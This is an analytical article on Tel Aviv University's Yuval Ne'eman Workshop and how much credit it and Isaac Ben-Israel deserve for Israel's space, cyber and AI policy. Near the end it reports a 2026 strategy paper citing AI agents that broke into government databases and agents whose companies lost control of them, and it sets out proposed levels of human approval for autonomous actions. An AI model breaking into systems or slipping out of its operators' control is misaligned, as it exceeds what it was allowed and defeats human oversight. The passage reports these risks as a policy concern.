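# The Yuval Ne'eman Workshop at Tel Aviv University and its influence on Israeli government policy

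## The workshop, its founder and its first government task force, 2002–2010

The Yuval Ne'eman Workshop for Science, Technology and Security is a small research and conference body at Tel Aviv University that studies how science and technology affect national security. Isaac Ben-Israel, a newly retired Israeli major general, launched it in 2002 with the university's Harold Hartog School of Policy and Government and its Security Studies Program. Between 2009 and 2018, Israel's leaders asked Ben-Israel to lead, or help lead, national planning efforts on space, cyber security and artificial intelligence. The workshop presents this work as partly its own, but that claim is hard to assess because Ben-Israel held several public offices while running the workshop.

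### The workshop and the Blavatnik Center

According to its *About* page, the Yuval Ne'eman Workshop publishes research and policy papers and has held more than 115 conferences and seminars, where army officers, security officials and politicians meet academics and company executives. Its main subjects are cyber security and space, but it has also covered missiles and guided weapons, robotics, nuclear energy, homeland security, artificial intelligence and government decision-making. Its biggest event is Cyber Week, a summer conference. The workshop has also used the Cyber Week website to advertise a forum for senior executives, meant to promote partnerships between government and business.

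The Yuval Ne'eman Workshop's *Our Team* page lists only five staff members: the executive director, Gili Drob-Hiesten, and four others who handle operations and finance, projects, content and partnerships. None of them has a researcher's title, so the research has to come from Ben-Israel and from people more loosely affiliated with the workshop. When the workshop claims credit for a national plan, it therefore matters who wrote it and in what capacity.

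The workshop is named after Yuval Ne'eman, the physicist and politician who in 1983 founded the Israel Space Agency, the government's civilian space body. It took his name some years after it opened. Avi Blizovsky (2005) still called it the Tel Aviv Workshop for Science, Technology and Security in an August 2005 article on the science news site Hayadan.

In 2014 Ben-Israel founded a larger center at the same university, the Blavatnik Interdisciplinary Cyber Research Center, and he heads both it and the workshop. The Blavatnik Center is more academic than the workshop, and around 2016 it drew on 50 faculty members and more than 200 cyber researchers, in fields from computer science and engineering to law and the humanities. According to Cyber Week, the university set it up jointly with the National Cyber Bureau, a policy unit in the Prime Minister's Office, and the bureau supports the center's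 research fund. A task force that Ben-Israel led in 2010–2011 had recommended creating the bureau, which went on to pay for research at a center he directs. This is not necessarily improper, since governments fund cyber research at many universities, but it means that people around the workshop have received support from the state as well as advising it.

### Ben-Israel's offices

Ben-Israel, born in 1949, served in the air force from 1967 to 2002. The Yuval Ne'eman Workshop's *Chairman* page outlines his career. He studied mathematics, physics and philosophy, earned a doctorate in 1988, and worked in air force operations, intelligence and weapons development. From 1991 to 1997 he ran military research and development, and in January 1998 he became a major general and head of the Defence Ministry's research and development directorate. From 2000 to 2002 he also sat on the board of Israel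 Aerospace Industries, the state-owned company that builds many of the country's satellites. Tel Aviv University made him a professor the year he retired.

He has headed the workshop ever since. These are the main posts he held alongside it:

| Post | Dates |
|---|---|
| Founder and chief executive, RAY-TOP (consulting company) | from 2002 or 2003 |
| Head, Security Studies Program, Tel Aviv University | 2004–2018 |
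| Deputy director, Hartog School, Tel Aviv University | 2005–2015 |
| Chair, Israel Space Agency | 2005–2022 |
| Member of the Knesset, Israel's parliament | June 2007–February 2009 |
| Chair, National Council for Research and Development | 2010–2016 |
| Head, Blavatnik Center | from 2014 |
| Partner, Cyber Security Group | from 2016 |

Some of the dates are uncertain. The workshop gives both 2002 and 2003 for RAY-TOP, and an older biography on the Cyber Week site says Ben-Israel stepped away from the Security Studies Program between 2007 and 2010, roughly when he was in parliament. Even so, his roles overlapped, and for most of the workshop's first fifteen years he helped to run both of the university bodies that had launched it with him. According to the published dates, he also kept his posts at the workshop and the space agency while he sat in the Knesset, where he served on the finance,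 science and security committees. From 2010 to 2016 he chaired both the space agency and the National Council for Research and Development, which advises the government on civilian research policy.

The space post was the first of the government posts. Prime Minister Ariel Sharon, who was also science minister, appointed Ben-Israel in 2005 to succeed Ne'eman as chair. The workshop dates its space policy research to the same year. That may be a coincidence, but it seems more likely that the workshop took up the subject because of its founder's appointment than that its research earned him the job.

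The workshop describes RAY-TOP's business as advising governments and industries on technological and strategic questions, while Blizovsky wrote in 2005 that it served the defence industry in Israel and abroad. Ben-Israel's official biographies do not name RAY-TOP's clients, so they do not show whether any client had a stake in the plans he later wrote.

### What would count as influence

A university workshop like this one can influence government policy in three ways. Its members can take public posts, either leaving their university posts or keeping them, write reports for the government, and hold conferences where ministers and officials hear arguments that may change their minds. On its *National Initiatives* page, the workshop makes a broad claim to "a pivotal role in advancing national projects".

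A claim like that needs evidence from outside the workshop. For a report, the best evidence is a government decision that cites it, followed by a budget or a new institution of the kind the report proposed. An appointment to a public post shows that a person had access, but it is evidence of the workshop's influence only if an official testifies that the workshop's research was a reason for it, or if the appointee's later decisions or budgets drew on that research. Influence is even harder to show for conferences, since a minister may speak at one simply to reach an audience. An official would have to testify that a policy started there, or a government decision would have to refer to the event.

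The government might also have done the same without the workshop. If several other people were urging the same thing at the same time, the workshop deserves less credit, however good its report was.

### The space task force

The Israel Space Agency had very little money for most of its history. The state had promised Ne'eman $5 million a year at the start, but by about 2007 the agency was getting around one million new Israeli shekels (NIS), according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel Space Agency short on funding*. Israel had a satellite industry, but the defence establishment had paid for most of it and in the late 2000s could no longer give it enough work.

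In August 2008 the head of Israel Aerospace Industries warned the director general of the Defence Ministry and Ben-Israel, who chaired the space agency, that the national space program faced a severe crisis, according to *The "Etgar" Program Administration* (2023), the State Comptroller of Israel's audit of the country's observation satellites. In 2009, according to the same audit, the company repeated the warning to the Knesset's science committee and to the chair of the National Economic Council in the Prime Minister's Office. Late that year the National Council for Research and Development, then under Oded Abramsky, separately recommended a special committee to write a multi-year space plan, Hayadan reported.

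In November 2009 President Shimon Peres, in coordination with Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, appointed a team to write a national space program. Daniel Hershkowitz, then science minister, described how this happened at a January 2012 press conference, which Hayadan covered in *The incoming CEO of the Israel Space Agency, Menachem Kidron*. In his account, the pressure came from a worried manufacturer and from the ministry, which was responsible for a poor agency. The ministry brought the problem to Peres, and a meeting at the president's residence, attended by Netanyahu and the leaders of the space sector, settled on a team. Neither Hershkowitz nor the State Comptroller traces the idea to a workshop paper or conference.

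Ben-Israel and Menachem Greenblum, director general of the science ministry, led the team. Its members included the space agency's director general, the head of the Defence Ministry's space program, academics, and representatives of the state-owned arms makers Israel Aerospace Industries and Rafael. The State Comptroller of Israel and Hershkowitz both identify Ben-Israel in this role as chairman of the space agency. The workshop lists the team's report among its own national initiatives on its *Israel's Space Initiative (Hebrew)* page, which notes the science ministry's imprint. That page names Ben-Israel as leader "with Dr. Deganit Paikovski and Ram Levi" and omits Greenblum, though the workshop's *About* page credits him. Levi was a member of the workshop, so it probably supplied some of the labour, but the report came from a presidential team that included officials and manufacturers.

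The team submitted *Space as a National Project* to the president and the prime minister in June 2010. The team argued that Israel's space industry had grown out of the military's need for satellites, but military orders could no longer sustain it. Foreign competition was also getting tougher, so the country risked losing its independence in space. It concluded that the government should fund a civilian program alongside the military one. Its nine main recommendations included setting a national space policy, spending NIS 300 million a year on civilian space for five years, and making the Israel Space Agency responsible for shaping the policy and carrying it out.

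The dates show clearly that Ben-Israel chaired the agency that stood to gain. Ynetnews' *Israel appoints Dr. Shimrit Maman as first female head of space agency* also gives his term as 2005 to 2022. Others had an interest too. The companies on the team would have competed for the money, and Menachem Kidron of Rafael, who by Ben-Israel's account had helped to formulate the plan, became the agency's director general in January 2012. In defence of the arrangement, these were the people who knew the field, and nobody hid their positions. Still, a plan in which an agency's chair requests much more money and authority for it is closer to a budget request than to independent academic advice.

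### What the government paid

In 2010 GPS Daily, citing the newspaper Haaretz, reported that the state budget did not include the planned $77.5 million a year. Ben-Israel, speaking as the agency's chair, warned that leaving it out would mean losing "two important years". The delay lasted about that long. In January 2012 Hershkowitz and the finance minister, Yuval Steinitz, agreed on NIS 165 million over two years, which Israel National News compared with about NIS 10 million over the previous two. The workshop is referring to this agreement when it dates a new national space program to 2012.

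Other sources give a figure of about NIS 180 million but disagree on the period it covered. Hershkowitz spoke of about NIS 180 million over two years. SpaceNews (2013) reported NIS 180 million a year, reaching the agency's accounts only in January 2013, and quoted Kidron using the same annual figure. The Finance Ministry, however, told the State Comptroller that it had agreed with the science ministry and the agency on NIS 180 million over three years. That is NIS 60 million a year, which fits the Comptroller's own range for the period, so the annual figure in SpaceNews is almost certainly wrong.

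| Period | Agency budget for the year (NIS million) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 2007 | about 1 | The Jerusalem Post |
| Two years before the 2012 agreement | about 5 | Israel National News |
| The team's request, June 2010 | 300 | State Comptroller of Israel |
| 2012–2018 | about 60–80 | State Comptroller of Israel |
| 2019 | 84.8 | State Comptroller of Israel |
| 2020 | 41.3 | State Comptroller of Israel |
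| 2021 | 151.7 | State Comptroller of Israel |
| 2022 | 117.6 | State Comptroller of Israel |

The team brought about a more than tenfold rise in the agency's budget, and in its 2012 announcement the science ministry linked the new money to the team's appointment. But through 2018 the government provided between 20 and 27 percent a year of what the team had requested, and the budget did not pass half of the target until 2021. The Finance Ministry said the full program did not fit the priorities the government had set from the 2012 budget onward.

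Hershkowitz's testimony also bears on who deserves credit for the funding that did come through. He praised the team's plan, but the person he thanked "first and foremost" for the money was Greenblum, who had kept up the negotiations with the treasury. He mentioned Ben-Israel as the agency's chair and the team's co-leader, but did not mention the workshop.

In early 2012 the National Council for Research and Development, by then chaired by Ben-Israel, set up a committee to follow on from the 2010 plan. In May 2015 the committee's head submitted its recommendations to Ben-Israel, who also chaired the space agency. Like the 2010 plan, they called for a stronger space agency and at least NIS 300 million a year for space. The science ministry drafted a government decision in February 2016 but held it back because it saw no point in bringing proposals to the government without Finance Ministry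 funding. The government never discussed the recommendations.

After Israel lost two communications satellites, the science minister appointed a third committee, which reported in December 2016. It endorsed the earlier conclusions and said the government had barely carried them out, further damaging the industry. Israel's State Comptroller later wrote that all three groups had recommended about NIS 300 million a year, but the third had asked for a base budget of NIS 110 million plus about NIS 150 million for infrastructure and satellites. Ben-Israel had co-led the first group and chaired the council behind the second, so their agreement on NIS 300 million is weaker evidence than agreement between separate sources would be.

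The national program that the workshop says began in 2012 was a funding agreement between two ministers. It was worth having, but the team had asked for much more. SpaceNews wrote that the government had approved the plan in mid-2010, but the State Comptroller found that as of July 2022 Israel still had no national space policy and no budgeted multi-year plan, and urged officials to seek the security cabinet's approval for one.

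Fadlon and Berkman (2024), researchers at Ben-Israel's own university, came to much the same view. In *National Programs in Israel*, a study from Tel Aviv University's Elrom Center for Air and Space Studies, they wrote that Israel had yet to formulate a comprehensive national space program. They looked for lessons in other fields and chose the national cyber program of 2010–2011 as one of two successes. Ben-Israel began work on that program within months of submitting the space report.

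## The 2010–2011 cyber task force and the agencies that followed

Israel already protected some civilian computer systems when Ben-Israel's cyber task force started work in late 2010. In December 2002 a committee of ministers had passed Resolution 84/B, which set rules for critical infrastructure and created the National Information Security Authority to apply them. The authority was a unit of the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service. It supervised bodies such as the state electricity company and the national water supplier, which had to employ security staff, follow its instructions and pay for the work themselves.

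In *Israel Defense Forces and National Cyber Defense*, Tabansky traces these rules to the Defence Ministry's research and development directorate, which warned other branches of government around the turn of the century that civilian infrastructure was vulnerable. Ben-Israel ran the directorate at the time. Tabansky, a Blavatnik Center researcher who has also written with him, does not say whether Ben-Israel was behind the warning, but Ben-Israel probably learned the subject in his government job, before the workshop existed.

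The 2002 rules did not cover most of the economy. Small businesses, charities and ordinary citizens had to protect themselves, and the police handled only clear cases of computer crime.

### Why Netanyahu asked for a plan

In mid-2010 the public learned of Stuxnet, a computer worm that had damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant by reprogramming the controllers that ran them. According to Tabansky, this pushed cyber security up political agendas worldwide and led Netanyahu to approach Ben-Israel. Cristiano (2020) notes in *Israel* that analysts attribute the worm to Israel and the United States, though neither has claimed it. If the analysts are right, some Israeli officials knew what such a weapon could do well before 2010, and the change that year was that everyone else knew too and might copy it.

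The Prime Minister's Office cited attacks on Israel itself, according to the May 2011 Globes report *Gov't sets up national cybernetic taskforce*. One attack shut down the Bank of Israel's website in 2008, and others hit many Israeli sites in June 2010, after Israel's clash with a Turkish flotilla.

Netanyahu also had an economic aim. According to the National Cyber Bureau, he ordered a task force in November 2010 to write plans that would place Israel among the top five countries in the field. Tabansky gives 2015 as the target date. Nobody seems to have defined how to measure a country's rank, which made the goal hard to check.

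### The task force and its recommendations

The task force worked through the National Council for Research and Development, which Ben-Israel chaired. About 80 specialists from the military, government ministries, universities and companies worked for six months in eight subcommittees, one of them classified. According to the Yuval Ne'eman Workshop, Ram Levi, the workshop member who had worked on the space report, coordinated them. The specialists considered how to encourage cyber technology, what infrastructure it needed, and how Israel should deal with the risks.

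The task force made twelve final recommendations, according to Housen-Couriel's *National Cyber Security Organisation* (2017), a study for NATO's cyber defence center in Estonia. Ben-Israel described the main ones to a Knesset committee in July 2011, as reported in Globes' *Israel vulnerable to cyber attack on civilian targets* (2011). He wanted a national cyber headquarters directly under the prime minister, with a budget of NIS 100 million, and an office for infrastructure and the civilian sector. He also asked for regulatory changes to help the industry, more research and development, and academic centers of excellence.

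A month later the government adopted a resolution with a more detailed list of eight tasks based on his principles. The table combines the two lists and compares them with what happened.

| Recommendation or task | What followed |
|---|---|
| Headquarters under the prime minister | The government created the National Cyber Bureau in August 2011. |
| NIS 100 million budget | The government capped the Bureau's 2011 budget at NIS 4.5 million. Four programs that the Bureau ran with ministries came to NIS 138 million for 2012–2014. |
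| Office for infrastructure and the civilian sector; a national "defense shell" | The government approved an operational authority in February 2015, and it opened in April 2016. |
| Academic research center | The state helped to pay for centers at most research universities, including the Blavatnik Center. |
| Research, industry and domestic technology | The Bureau's programs included NIS 80 million for industry, NIS 32 million for academic research and NIS 10 million for joint civilian and military technology. |
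| Tools for emergencies | The Bureau set up a situation room, and a national emergency response team began work in July 2014. |
| Center for high-performance computing | In 2026 the State Comptroller still found a wide gap between budgets and results in supercomputing. |
| Simulation and accreditation of cyber technology | The Bureau's early list of activities includes a committee to define cyber professions, but no accreditation of technology. |
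| Better export procedures and oversight | The same list has no entry on exports. |
| Regulatory change | The government issued a series of decisions, but by June 2026 a general cyber law had passed only its first reading. |

The NIS 4.5 million covered only the last months of 2011, so it is not evidence that the government rejected the larger sum. The four programs, which are only part of the Bureau's budget, average NIS 46 million a year, and in May 2011 Ben-Israel had told Globes that Israel would invest "hundreds of millions of shekels". On the whole, the government created institutions and research funds quickly but changed the law much more slowly.

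### The 2011 resolution

Unlike the space plan, the cyber report led to a formal government decision. On August 7, 2011, the cabinet passed Resolution 3611, *Advancing National Cyberspace Capabilities* (Government of Israel, 2011). It gave the head of the new Bureau 90 days from his appointment to submit a work plan "based on the working principles outlined by" Ben-Israel, identified in the text as chair of the National Council for Research and Development. The plan's first item was to ask Israel's higher education authorities to look into an academic cyber research center like the one Ben-Israel later headed. The National Council was to keep advancing his recommendations until the Bureau opened.

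Ravid (2014), in *Israeli security agencies in turf battle over cyber war; Netanyahu to decide*, wrote that Ben-Israel had drafted the resolution himself. If so, the passage naming him is weaker evidence of outside recognition. But it would also mean that ministers let an adviser draft the decision that adopted his own advice, which is a very direct form of influence.

The Bureau was an advisory body that could recommend policy, coordinate ministries, promote research and decide who was responsible for a subject when this was unclear. The resolution did not apply to the army, the police, the Shin Bet, the foreign intelligence service Mossad or the defence establishment, which were to agree separate arrangements with the Bureau. It also left open how far the Shin Bet's responsibility for civilian infrastructure would change.

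The Bureau began work in January 2012 under Eviatar Matania. He was a mathematician with a doctorate in judgment and decision-making, and had graduated from Talpiot, an elite military science program. His official biography from those years mentions a master's degree from Tel Aviv University but no connection to the workshop.

### The fight with the Shin Bet

By 2013 officials were arguing over who should protect large companies that did not count as critical infrastructure, such as the drugmaker Teva and the airline El Al. Matania's staff proposed a new agency under the Bureau, partly to keep the Shin Bet out of private firms' computers. The Shin Bet replied that defenses were not enough and that someone had to catch attackers while they were still planning, as the agency did with terrorists.

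Netanyahu kept asking for more opinions. According to Ravid, who spoke to five current and former senior officials, national security adviser Yaakov Amidror sided with the Bureau, but Amidror's successor, Yossi Cohen, sided completely with the Shin Bet. Netanyahu then turned to Ben-Israel, who assembled a second team with representatives of all the institutions involved. The team backed the Bureau after a few months.

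Ben-Israel was not neutral, since he had designed one of the two competing agencies. Amidror had reached the same conclusion before him. But Netanyahu's last two security advisers disagreed, so another opinion from someone he trusted could easily have decided the matter. This may be the clearest case of Ben-Israel affecting a decision that could have gone either way.

Other factors pushed in the same direction. According to Tabansky, Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance, which began in June 2013, made people more wary of letting an intelligence agency into civilian networks. In Al-Monitor's *How Israel balances cyber security, privacy* (2015), Ben-Israel also cited privacy in explaining why the cyber body should be independent of the Shin Bet. RSIS (2014), a Singapore school of international studies, described large cyber attacks on Israel's civilian communications during that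 summer's war in Gaza. These attacks made further delay harder to defend.

Netanyahu announced his decision on September 21, 2014. In the Government of Israel's *New National Authority for Operative Cyber Defense* (2014), his office credited "comprehensive and thorough staff work" but did not name Ben-Israel. It put Matania in charge of setting up the new body. The cabinet approved the plan in February 2015 as Resolution 2444. The National Cyber Security Authority opened in April 2016 to defend civilian networks, and over about a year it took over the Shin Bet's infrastructure unit. The Bureau remained responsible for policy and long-term development.

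In December 2017 the cabinet ended this division by merging the two agencies into the National Cyber Directorate. *Persistent Aggrandizement?*, Chachko's essay for the Hoover Institution, attributes the merger partly to overlapping powers and duplicated bureaucracy. In Resolution 2444, the government had already planned to build up the authority over 2015–2017 and then reconsider the long-term structure. The directorate had both policy and operational duties, so it went well beyond the advisory bureau of 2011 and was closer to the full set of proposals that Ben-Israel had put to the Knesset.

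### Who deserves the credit

On its page *Israel's Cyber Security Strategy*, the workshop lists the task force among its national initiatives and says that it "helped shape Israel's national cyber policy". The task force did help shape that policy, but its connection to the workshop is harder to establish. For that connection, the page relies on two people, Ben-Israel as leader and Levi as coordinator.

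The 2011 resolution and the Bureau's history both identify Ben-Israel by his government post, and neither mentions the workshop. Housen-Couriel and Tabansky also omit it from their descriptions of the task force, although both held positions at its sister center and so had more reason than most to mention it. Levi's role suggests that the workshop supplied some staff work, as it probably had for the space plan. But he was one coordinator among some 80 specialists, and no official account traces a recommendation to workshop research.

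Ben-Israel himself has a much stronger claim to influence. He led the task force, the government adopted its main proposal within a year, and the prime minister turned to him again when the arrangement ran into trouble. However, much of the detailed history comes from participants or people who worked close to them. The Bureau's account dates from Matania's time as its head, and Tabansky was Ben-Israel's colleague. Independent scholarship only partly solves this problem. Cristiano cites a 2017 article by Dmitry Adamsky, a scholar of strategy, for the finding that the task force wanted to restructure cyber governance substantially, but also relies on a 2015 work by Tabansky and Ben-Israel.

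Israel would probably have set up some kind of national cyber body without Ben-Israel. Stuxnet had alarmed governments around the world, and he told Globes that the British prime minister, David Cameron, was cutting everything except cyber defence. Ravid called cyber Netanyahu's personal project, and Chachko writes that reform had long been one of his priorities. Netanyahu's instructions to the task force already included the goal of making Israel one of the top five countries in the field, so the task force did not come up with it.

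The security services had protected critical infrastructure for years before the task force met, and defence representatives sat on it. Their veterans also supplied much of the skill behind Israel's cyber companies, which Cristiano links to military training as well as government money. Many causes therefore lay behind the success Netanyahu described in December 2017, when he said that Israel was meeting its top-five goal (Rojkes Dombe, 2017, *Israel to Unify National Cyber Units*).

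Ben-Israel most plausibly influenced the kind of agency Israel created. The Shin Bet already had the people, legal powers and experience, so expanding its role would have been the easy choice. Israel instead built a civilian agency under the prime minister, whose remit included universities and industry. Ben-Israel argued for that model in 2011 and again in 2014. Matania also argued for it, and he deserves much of the credit for making it work because he ran the Bureau for six years.

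Matania was due to leave at the end of 2017. He later became a professor at Tel Aviv University and worked with Ben-Israel on the 2020 AI report. Levi moved to a private cyber firm. Both careers show how easily people in this field move between government, the university and business. But Matania joined the university after his government service, so his move is not evidence that the workshop had placed him in the Bureau.

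### How the agency has performed

In June 2026 the State Comptroller of Israel published an audit of the country's readiness for cyber attacks before and during the war that began on October 7, 2023. The auditors worked from February 2023 to June 2025, surveyed 21 important organisations, and examined the Directorate and other government bodies.

The auditors' central finding about the war was that no cyber attack had significantly harmed the economy by June 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post, though hundreds of incidents in the first seven months could have caused serious damage. The Directorate said its work with partners had kept Israel's enemies from major achievements. The auditors credited the Directorate with closing some critical gaps during the fighting.

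Preparation had been poor, however. The Directorate and the national emergency authority held no national cyber drill in the six years before the war. From 2020 to June 2025, the Directorate failed to submit the required twice-yearly reports on the protection of computer systems to the prime minister and other officials. Seven of the 21 organisations scored 60 or lower on an index of readiness for a major incident, and four had no incident-response team, in-house or hired.

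One of the failures concerns the national concept for cyber emergencies, which the 2011 resolution required the Bureau to write. The document existed, but officials had not updated it for many years, and the Directorate never told the cyber units responsible for each sector to follow it, even during the war.

The Directorate also lacked power over much of the economy. Its professional guidelines for the sector units were only recommendations, because Israel still had no permanent cyber law. According to Chachko, the heads of the main security agencies objected to a draft law in 2017, saying that it ignored their existing authority. The government published another draft in 2018, but political deadlock and then the pandemic stalled it. In January 2024 Netanyahu asked for a bill within three months, and ministries were still arguing over it in June 2025. The Knesset passed a bill on its first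 reading the day before the audit came out, according to Ynetnews' *Government indifference, exposed databases*.

The agency is not solely to blame for this. In the decade before the war and up to mid-2025, prime ministers held just one security cabinet meeting devoted to cyber, in 2018. Netanyahu was in office for most of that time. A direct line to the prime minister was central to the 2011 design, but it is much less useful if the prime minister rarely brings the subject to his ministers.

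In October 2026 the Directorate's head, Yossi Karadi, sent a strategy paper on artificial intelligence to foreign leaders and the heads of cyber defence organisations. The trade publication People and Computers summarised it as a warning that the world was on its way to losing control of AI. According to Israel National News, Karadi argued that attacks are becoming so fast that defensive systems will have to act before a human can approve each step. He cited cases in which AI agents had broken into government databases and companies had lost control of their agents. He wrote that the more freedom a system has, the harder it is to understand its decisions, stop it in time or establish who is responsible for a mistake.

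His example was an automated defence system that detects an attack exploiting a previously unknown flaw and has seconds to decide whether to cut off part of a network. Doing so stops the attack if the system is right, but may shut down a hospital or the electricity supply if it is wrong.

Karadi proposed that governments sort such actions into four levels. AI systems could take some actions on their own and others only within limits fixed in advance. A third group would need human approval. Autonomous systems would be barred from actions with irreversible national consequences, because the power to take them would be a sovereign one that no government may delegate.

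## The 2020 AI report and the national AI plans that followed

In May 2018 the National Security Council, which advises the prime minister, appointed Ben-Israel and Matania to write a national plan for artificial intelligence and other core technologies. According to the State Comptroller of Israel's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an audit of the country's preparedness, the Council acted on Netanyahu's orders, and the aim was to place Israel among the top five countries in these fields. Netanyahu had set the same goal for cyber in 2010. Globes' *Israel's national AI plan unveiled* (November 2019) reports both that Netanyahu asked for the committee and that Ben-Israel and Matania established it with his support, which makes it less clear whose idea the project was.

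They named the project the National Initiative for Secured Intelligent Systems and ran it much like the cyber task force, but on a larger scale. About 300 people from government, the army, universities and industry took part, and the experts volunteered for about two years. *Harnessing Innovation*, a paper for a Council of Europe committee (Ben-Israel, Matania and Friedman, 2020), reports 15 working groups, while the State Comptroller reports 14.

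The workshop published the final report in September 2020, which gives it a stronger claim to credit for this plan than for the cyber plan. It calls Ben Israel and Matania's *The National Initiative For Secured Intelligent Systems* (2020) a "Workshop special report to the Prime Minister" on its page for the document. But the National Security Council commissioned the report, and the workshop's staff was so small that nearly all of the contributors must have come from elsewhere. The coordinator, Leehe Friedman, taught at IDC Herzliya, a private college.

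### The recommendations

Ben-Israel and Matania's main recommendations were that the government treat AI as a national priority, adopt a long-term plan for the field, spend NIS 10 billion on research and development over five years, and set up an AI directorate in the Prime Minister's Office. They thought the directorate was essential because so many ministries and agencies were involved in technology policy. They warned that if the government decided against one, it should think hard before spending more on AI, because the money might be wasted.

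The budget figure seems to have started as a rule of thumb. In the 2019 draft, the two men proposed an annual investment in AI equal to 10 to 20 percent of the roughly NIS 10 billion that the government spent each year on technological research and development, or NIS 1–2 billion. The final figure of NIS 10 billion is the top of this range over five years, and four times what Globes gave as the cost of the entire cyber program. It reflects the priority they thought AI deserved, not the total cost of particular projects.

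Some items had cost estimates. One working group wanted a supercomputer that would rank about 20th in the world, with the option to replace a fifth of its components each year. The group put the cost at about NIS 1 billion for 2021–2025, according to *Recommendations of the Nagel Committee*, a November 2025 article from the Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), a Tel Aviv think tank.

The plan also proposed new university research centers to address the shortage of researchers. University scientists would be allowed to keep up to 80 percent of the rights and royalties from their inventions, to discourage them from leaving for large technology companies. The draft named agriculture as the most promising field for Israeli AI because it faced fewer privacy restrictions than medicine.

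### Regulation and ethics

The report called for only "the minimum ethical and regulatory framework necessary" to allow innovation and keep Israel's lead. A working group under Karin Nahon wrote a detailed appendix with six principles: fairness, accountability, respect for human rights, cyber and data protection, safety, and a competitive market. Ben-Israel and colleagues explain that riskier activities would be regulated more strictly, and that a map of the development process would help developers see where ethical problems tend to arise. The appendix also recommended regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under relaxed rules while a regulator watches.

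Safety was one of six principles in a plan whose main purpose was to speed up AI. The appendix and the main text also differed on privacy. The appendix treated it as a human right, but the main text urged the government to remove privacy and regulatory burdens on sharing health data.

Ordinary citizens had no part in the plan. It recognised that people would avoid AI systems they did not trust, yet it proposed no way for the public to question how the government used such systems or to help set the rules. The French national strategy, which the ethics group drew on, had proposed a public forum for this purpose. The Israeli plan covered health care, schools and government services, where the public had an obvious interest, even if a plan commissioned on grounds of national security was never going to be a public consultation and the Knesset could have held one later.

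In October 2020 Ben-Israel and colleagues presented these ideas to the Council of Europe committee as Israel's proposed approach. No government had approved the report, and they added that they were writing in a personal capacity and that the paper did not necessarily reflect government policy.

### Why no government adopted it

The first to object to the draft were members of the project's own steering committee from the Finance Ministry's budget department, the Council for Higher Education and the Israel Innovation Authority, which funds industrial research. In a letter quoted in Globes' *Critics slam draft national AI plan*, they complained that nobody had explained "why government intervention of the proposed type is needed". They wrote that Israel already had more than 2,000 AI startups and that investors would put over $1 billion into them in 2019.

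One opponent, speaking anonymously, called the proposed directorate "a great error". Israel already had the Telem Forum, through which government agencies that fund research voluntarily pool money for shared infrastructure. The critic thought the agencies could work together well through Telem, and that a new body would only come into conflict with them.

The critics were right that private money was plentiful. Ben-Israel and colleagues cite an even higher Innovation Authority figure, $4 billion for 2019, though they count only 1,024 startups. But private investors had little reason to pay for university professors or a national research computer. The critics also had a stake in the outcome, because the Finance Ministry, the Innovation Authority and the Council for Higher Education's budgeting committee all belonged to Telem, and a directorate would have taken over some of their work.

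Ben-Israel and Matania took the draft to Netanyahu in May or June 2019, after an April election that had failed to produce a government. According to Ben-Israel, Netanyahu told them to "wait another month, I'll win the elections", and said that approving the plan without a budget would achieve nothing. Neither the September 2019 election nor the one in March 2020 gave him a clear victory.

The State Comptroller of Israel found that nobody had ever presented the report's recommendations to the government and that no authorized government forum had discussed them. Political instability, which industry experts blamed in The Media Line's *Israel's AI Sector Falling 'Far, Far Behind' Other Countries*, does not fully explain this. Netanyahu led a government again by September 2020, when the report came out, and ministers could at least have discussed the plan even though that government had not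 passed a budget.

The auditors placed much of the responsibility on the National Security Council. It had received the final draft in December 2019 and was supposed to set up a team from several ministries soon after the project ended, then bring recommendations to the prime minister and the cabinet. Instead it waited about a year and a half, which the auditors attributed to administrative problems unrelated to the quality of the work.

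At Tel Aviv University's AI Week in 2022, Ben-Israel defended Israel's lack of a national AI strategy on a panel with Orna Berry, who had led a later committee. He argued that Israel had never had a national defence strategy and had done very well without one. In his view, this approach was more chaotic than that of other countries but also more agile, which was an advantage for emerging technologies. His position is hard to reconcile with his own report, subtitled "A National Strategy for Israel", which had warned against dispersing money without central direction. He may have changed his mind, or he may have been making the best of not getting the strategy he had proposed.

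### The Telem committee and the money

The bodies that had opposed the directorate had started work on an alternative through Telem before the workshop published its report. In February 2020, Telem's chair appointed a committee under Berry, a former government chief scientist and Google Israel executive, to examine whether the government needed to speed up AI development.

The committee reported in December 2020. In its summary, the Telem Forum called for NIS 5.26 billion, including NIS 1.9 billion for national computing infrastructure and a little over NIS 1 billion each for universities, industry and defence. It also acknowledged earlier "significant works", including the 2020 AI report team's work on computing power and quantum technology. This is written evidence from a rival committee that officials used part of the report. However, the Berry committee did not take up the idea of a directorate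 and put off deciding who would run the program.

The Finance Ministry would not fund even this smaller plan all at once, so the committee agreed with the ministry's budget division on a "first pulse", limited to supercomputing, language processing and part of the academic program. In August 2021 Naftali Bennett's new government approved about NIS 550 million for 2021–2023. In February 2023 Netanyahu's next government approved up to NIS 500 million more.

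The table compares these sums with the NIS 10 billion that Ben-Israel and Matania had requested.

| Plan or decision | NIS million | Share of the original NIS 10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 AI report, five years | 10,000 | 100% |
| Berry committee, five years | 5,260 | 53% |
| Both phases the government approved | about 1,050 | about 10% |
| First phase only | about 550 | 5.5% |
| Signed agreements under the first phase by the end of 2023 | 220 | 2.2% |

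The last row overstates what the government had achieved, since tens of millions of shekels in those agreements had not yet led to any work. The government also approved the money to carry out Berry's recommendations, not the 2020 AI report as such.

The worst results were in supercomputing, the area where the Berry committee had credited the 2020 AI report's experts. Officials had committed only NIS 30 million of NIS 270 million. The Berry committee had also recommended scholarships for about 1,000 research students, but the higher education budgeting committee awarded only about 50. Telem's members did not sign the agreement for the second phase until September 2024.

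The Innovation Ministry tried to produce a broader program in 2022, but its work stalled after the government changed. In late 2024 the State Comptroller concluded that Israel still had no long-term AI strategy and no single body responsible for one. The auditors partly linked these gaps to Israel's fall in international rankings, from fifth to ninth in an index by the media company Tortoise and from 20th to 30th in one by the consultancy Oxford Insights.

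The rankings are weak evidence. INSS found that Israel's Oxford score rose sharply in 2024 because the compilers had mistaken a ministry document on regulatory principles for an adopted national policy. The spending record is much stronger evidence. The Israel Innovation Authority (2025) described the program's achievements as "impressive" in all its areas, but the authority had helped to run the program and still called for more national activity. CTech, an Israeli technology news site, noted that Telem was a voluntary body without the power to push government decisions forward.

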